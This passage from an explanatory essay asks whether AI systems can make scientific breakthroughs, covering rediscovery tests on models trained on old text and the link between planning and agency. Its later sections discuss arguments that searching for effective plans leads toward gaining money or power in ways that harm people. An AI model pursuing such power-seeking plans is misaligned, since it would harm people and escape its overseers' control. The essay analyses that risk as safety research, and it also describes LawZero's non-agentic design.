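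Bisht and colleagues use battery research to explain the difficulty. A program can propose materials for almost any property a scientist specifies, but the scientist first has to decide whether the main obstacle is conductivity, stability or the cost of manufacture. That decision depends on what the field needs and what laboratories can test, and it is hard to turn into a score. Similarly, Krenn and Champion report that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting, even after more than a hundred research leaders helped to rate over 4,000 AI-generated ideas.

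AI systems also have trouble revising their beliefs in response to evidence. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs in which AI agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. By contrast, Dunbar's successful students made a surprising result their new goal. Bisht and colleagues largely exempt mathematics from their criticism because a proof checker can report an error within seconds. They also accept that individual scientists are often biased, but think the fair comparison for AI is with the scientific community, which has ways of correcting them.

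These weaknesses don't undermine the claim that AI science requires planning, because when people choose the problem and supply the outcome, the system still has to find a way to reach it. But they are a reason against inferring what AI needs directly from human careers. Great scientists are often good at both choosing important problems and solving them, whereas current AI systems can be very good at solving problems without being good at choosing them.

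### Models that have not read the answer

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test in February 2026. Researchers would train a model only on knowledge available by 1911, so that it could not repeat a published account of general relativity, and see whether it could arrive at the theory, as Einstein did in 1915.

Early attempts to have AI rediscover modern physics have mostly failed, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a feature in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it some of the observations that led to modern physics. When he gave it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model usually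 imitated the language of old physics without following the reasoning. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* gives the model's size as 3.3 billion parameters, which is small, so its failure is weak evidence about what a much larger model could do.

Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on pre-1931 text. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. But according to 张, this model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 historical events to test several such models. The models generally kept to their cutoff dates, but a correct answer about an earlier event could still come from a text written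 later.

Other researchers have tried to hide the answer from modern models.

| Test | When the model could use the familiar name | When it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two explanations reinterprets known results | 87% correct | 48% correct, about the same as guessing |
| Recreating well-known algorithms | Higher success | Success fell by 19–39% when the model could not write the name |

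*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model on only five episodes, two of them invented, and the model still recognised relativity from its algebra after the researchers had changed the names. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), Zhao, Luo and colleagues used a training method that suppresses a model's knowledge of an algorithm, and models then failed to recreate nearly half of the algorithms. Both tests suggest that a model may seem to reason its way to an old discovery when it is partly remembering it.

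Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that such failures occur because language models can generalise from data, and may be able to derive consequences from axioms, but cannot make the leap from limited experience to new axioms. Einstein is his main example, because he had very little data that contradicted Newton. This account fits how Einstein reached the equivalence principle fairly well, but it leaves out the years he then spent testing equations against his requirements. A system might be able to do that testing even if a person had to supply the first idea.

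None of these tests has yet compared systems that plan with systems that don't. An informative test would use the same 1911 model in both kinds of system, with equal computation. If the model found the field equations only when it could keep a list of requirements and return to it over many attempts, that would support Gillen and Barnett. If it did as well by making many separate guesses, their argument would look weaker.

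### Planning a proof and wanting something from the world

A system can plan towards an outcome inside a task without having preferences about anything outside it. A chess program compares moves by their consequences on the board, but does nothing to distract its opponent. A theorem prover may choose a lemma because it will help prove a later one. Krenn's search programs have designed quantum physics experiments that no human had found. People gave the programs their goals. Physicists often needed weeks to understand why the designs worked.

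*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, argues that this separation offers limited protection. Suppose someone asks a system only to write a plan for curing cancer. Most possible plans would fail, and many of those that would work involve gaining money or power, often in ways that harm people. The danger therefore comes partly from searching for an effective plan, even if the system never acts.

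Ngo replied in a comment by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it is clearly wrong about chess, and he guessed that it was also wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. The argument is therefore incomplete without a further reason to class cancer research as dangerous. Another commenter suggested that the risk depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. This distinction seems useful, since a proof can be extremely hard but require only computing power, whereas a cancer project needs patients, laboratories and money.

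Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI researcher, doubts that people can separate new understanding from agency so cleanly. In a 2022 essay he argued that an idea is useful only to a mind that can apply it and extend it to new situations, and that this requires agency. If people search for understanding they lack, they may find something that can keep making discoveries and has its own aims. New concepts may also change what a system's old goals mean. Something like this happened to Einstein. His requirement that all states of motion be equivalent helped him find general relativity, but the finished theory did not satisfy it.

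Benson-Tilsen deliberately stated his claims very broadly, and they seem not to hold for some existing systems. The bin-packing search, for example, found a new rule without producing anything that had aims. He could reply that this took very little new understanding, but the essay gives no way to measure how much would be enough. He also left open whether a mind could use new understanding while keeping its old values.

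LawZero, an organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a system that understands the world but has no goals in it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want a system with a great deal of intelligence but little goal-directedness and few affordances. One part of it would generate hypotheses and explanations, and another would estimate how likely each is to be true. During training, the estimator would get no feedback on whether its answers had good or bad results, so training would not lead it to favour answers that change the world.

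This is difficult because predictions can affect what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the estimator how likely an event would be under each of several answers it might give, but they say making these estimates accurate is still an open problem.

Their system would also do only part of a scientist's work, because it would not run experiments or seek understanding beyond what it could infer from past data. Krebs could not have established the urea cycle that way, because the data he needed did not exist until he added ornithine to slices of liver. People could ask the system what each possible experiment would probably show, then choose one and run it themselves. This work would still involve planning, but people would hold the goal and decide what to do next.
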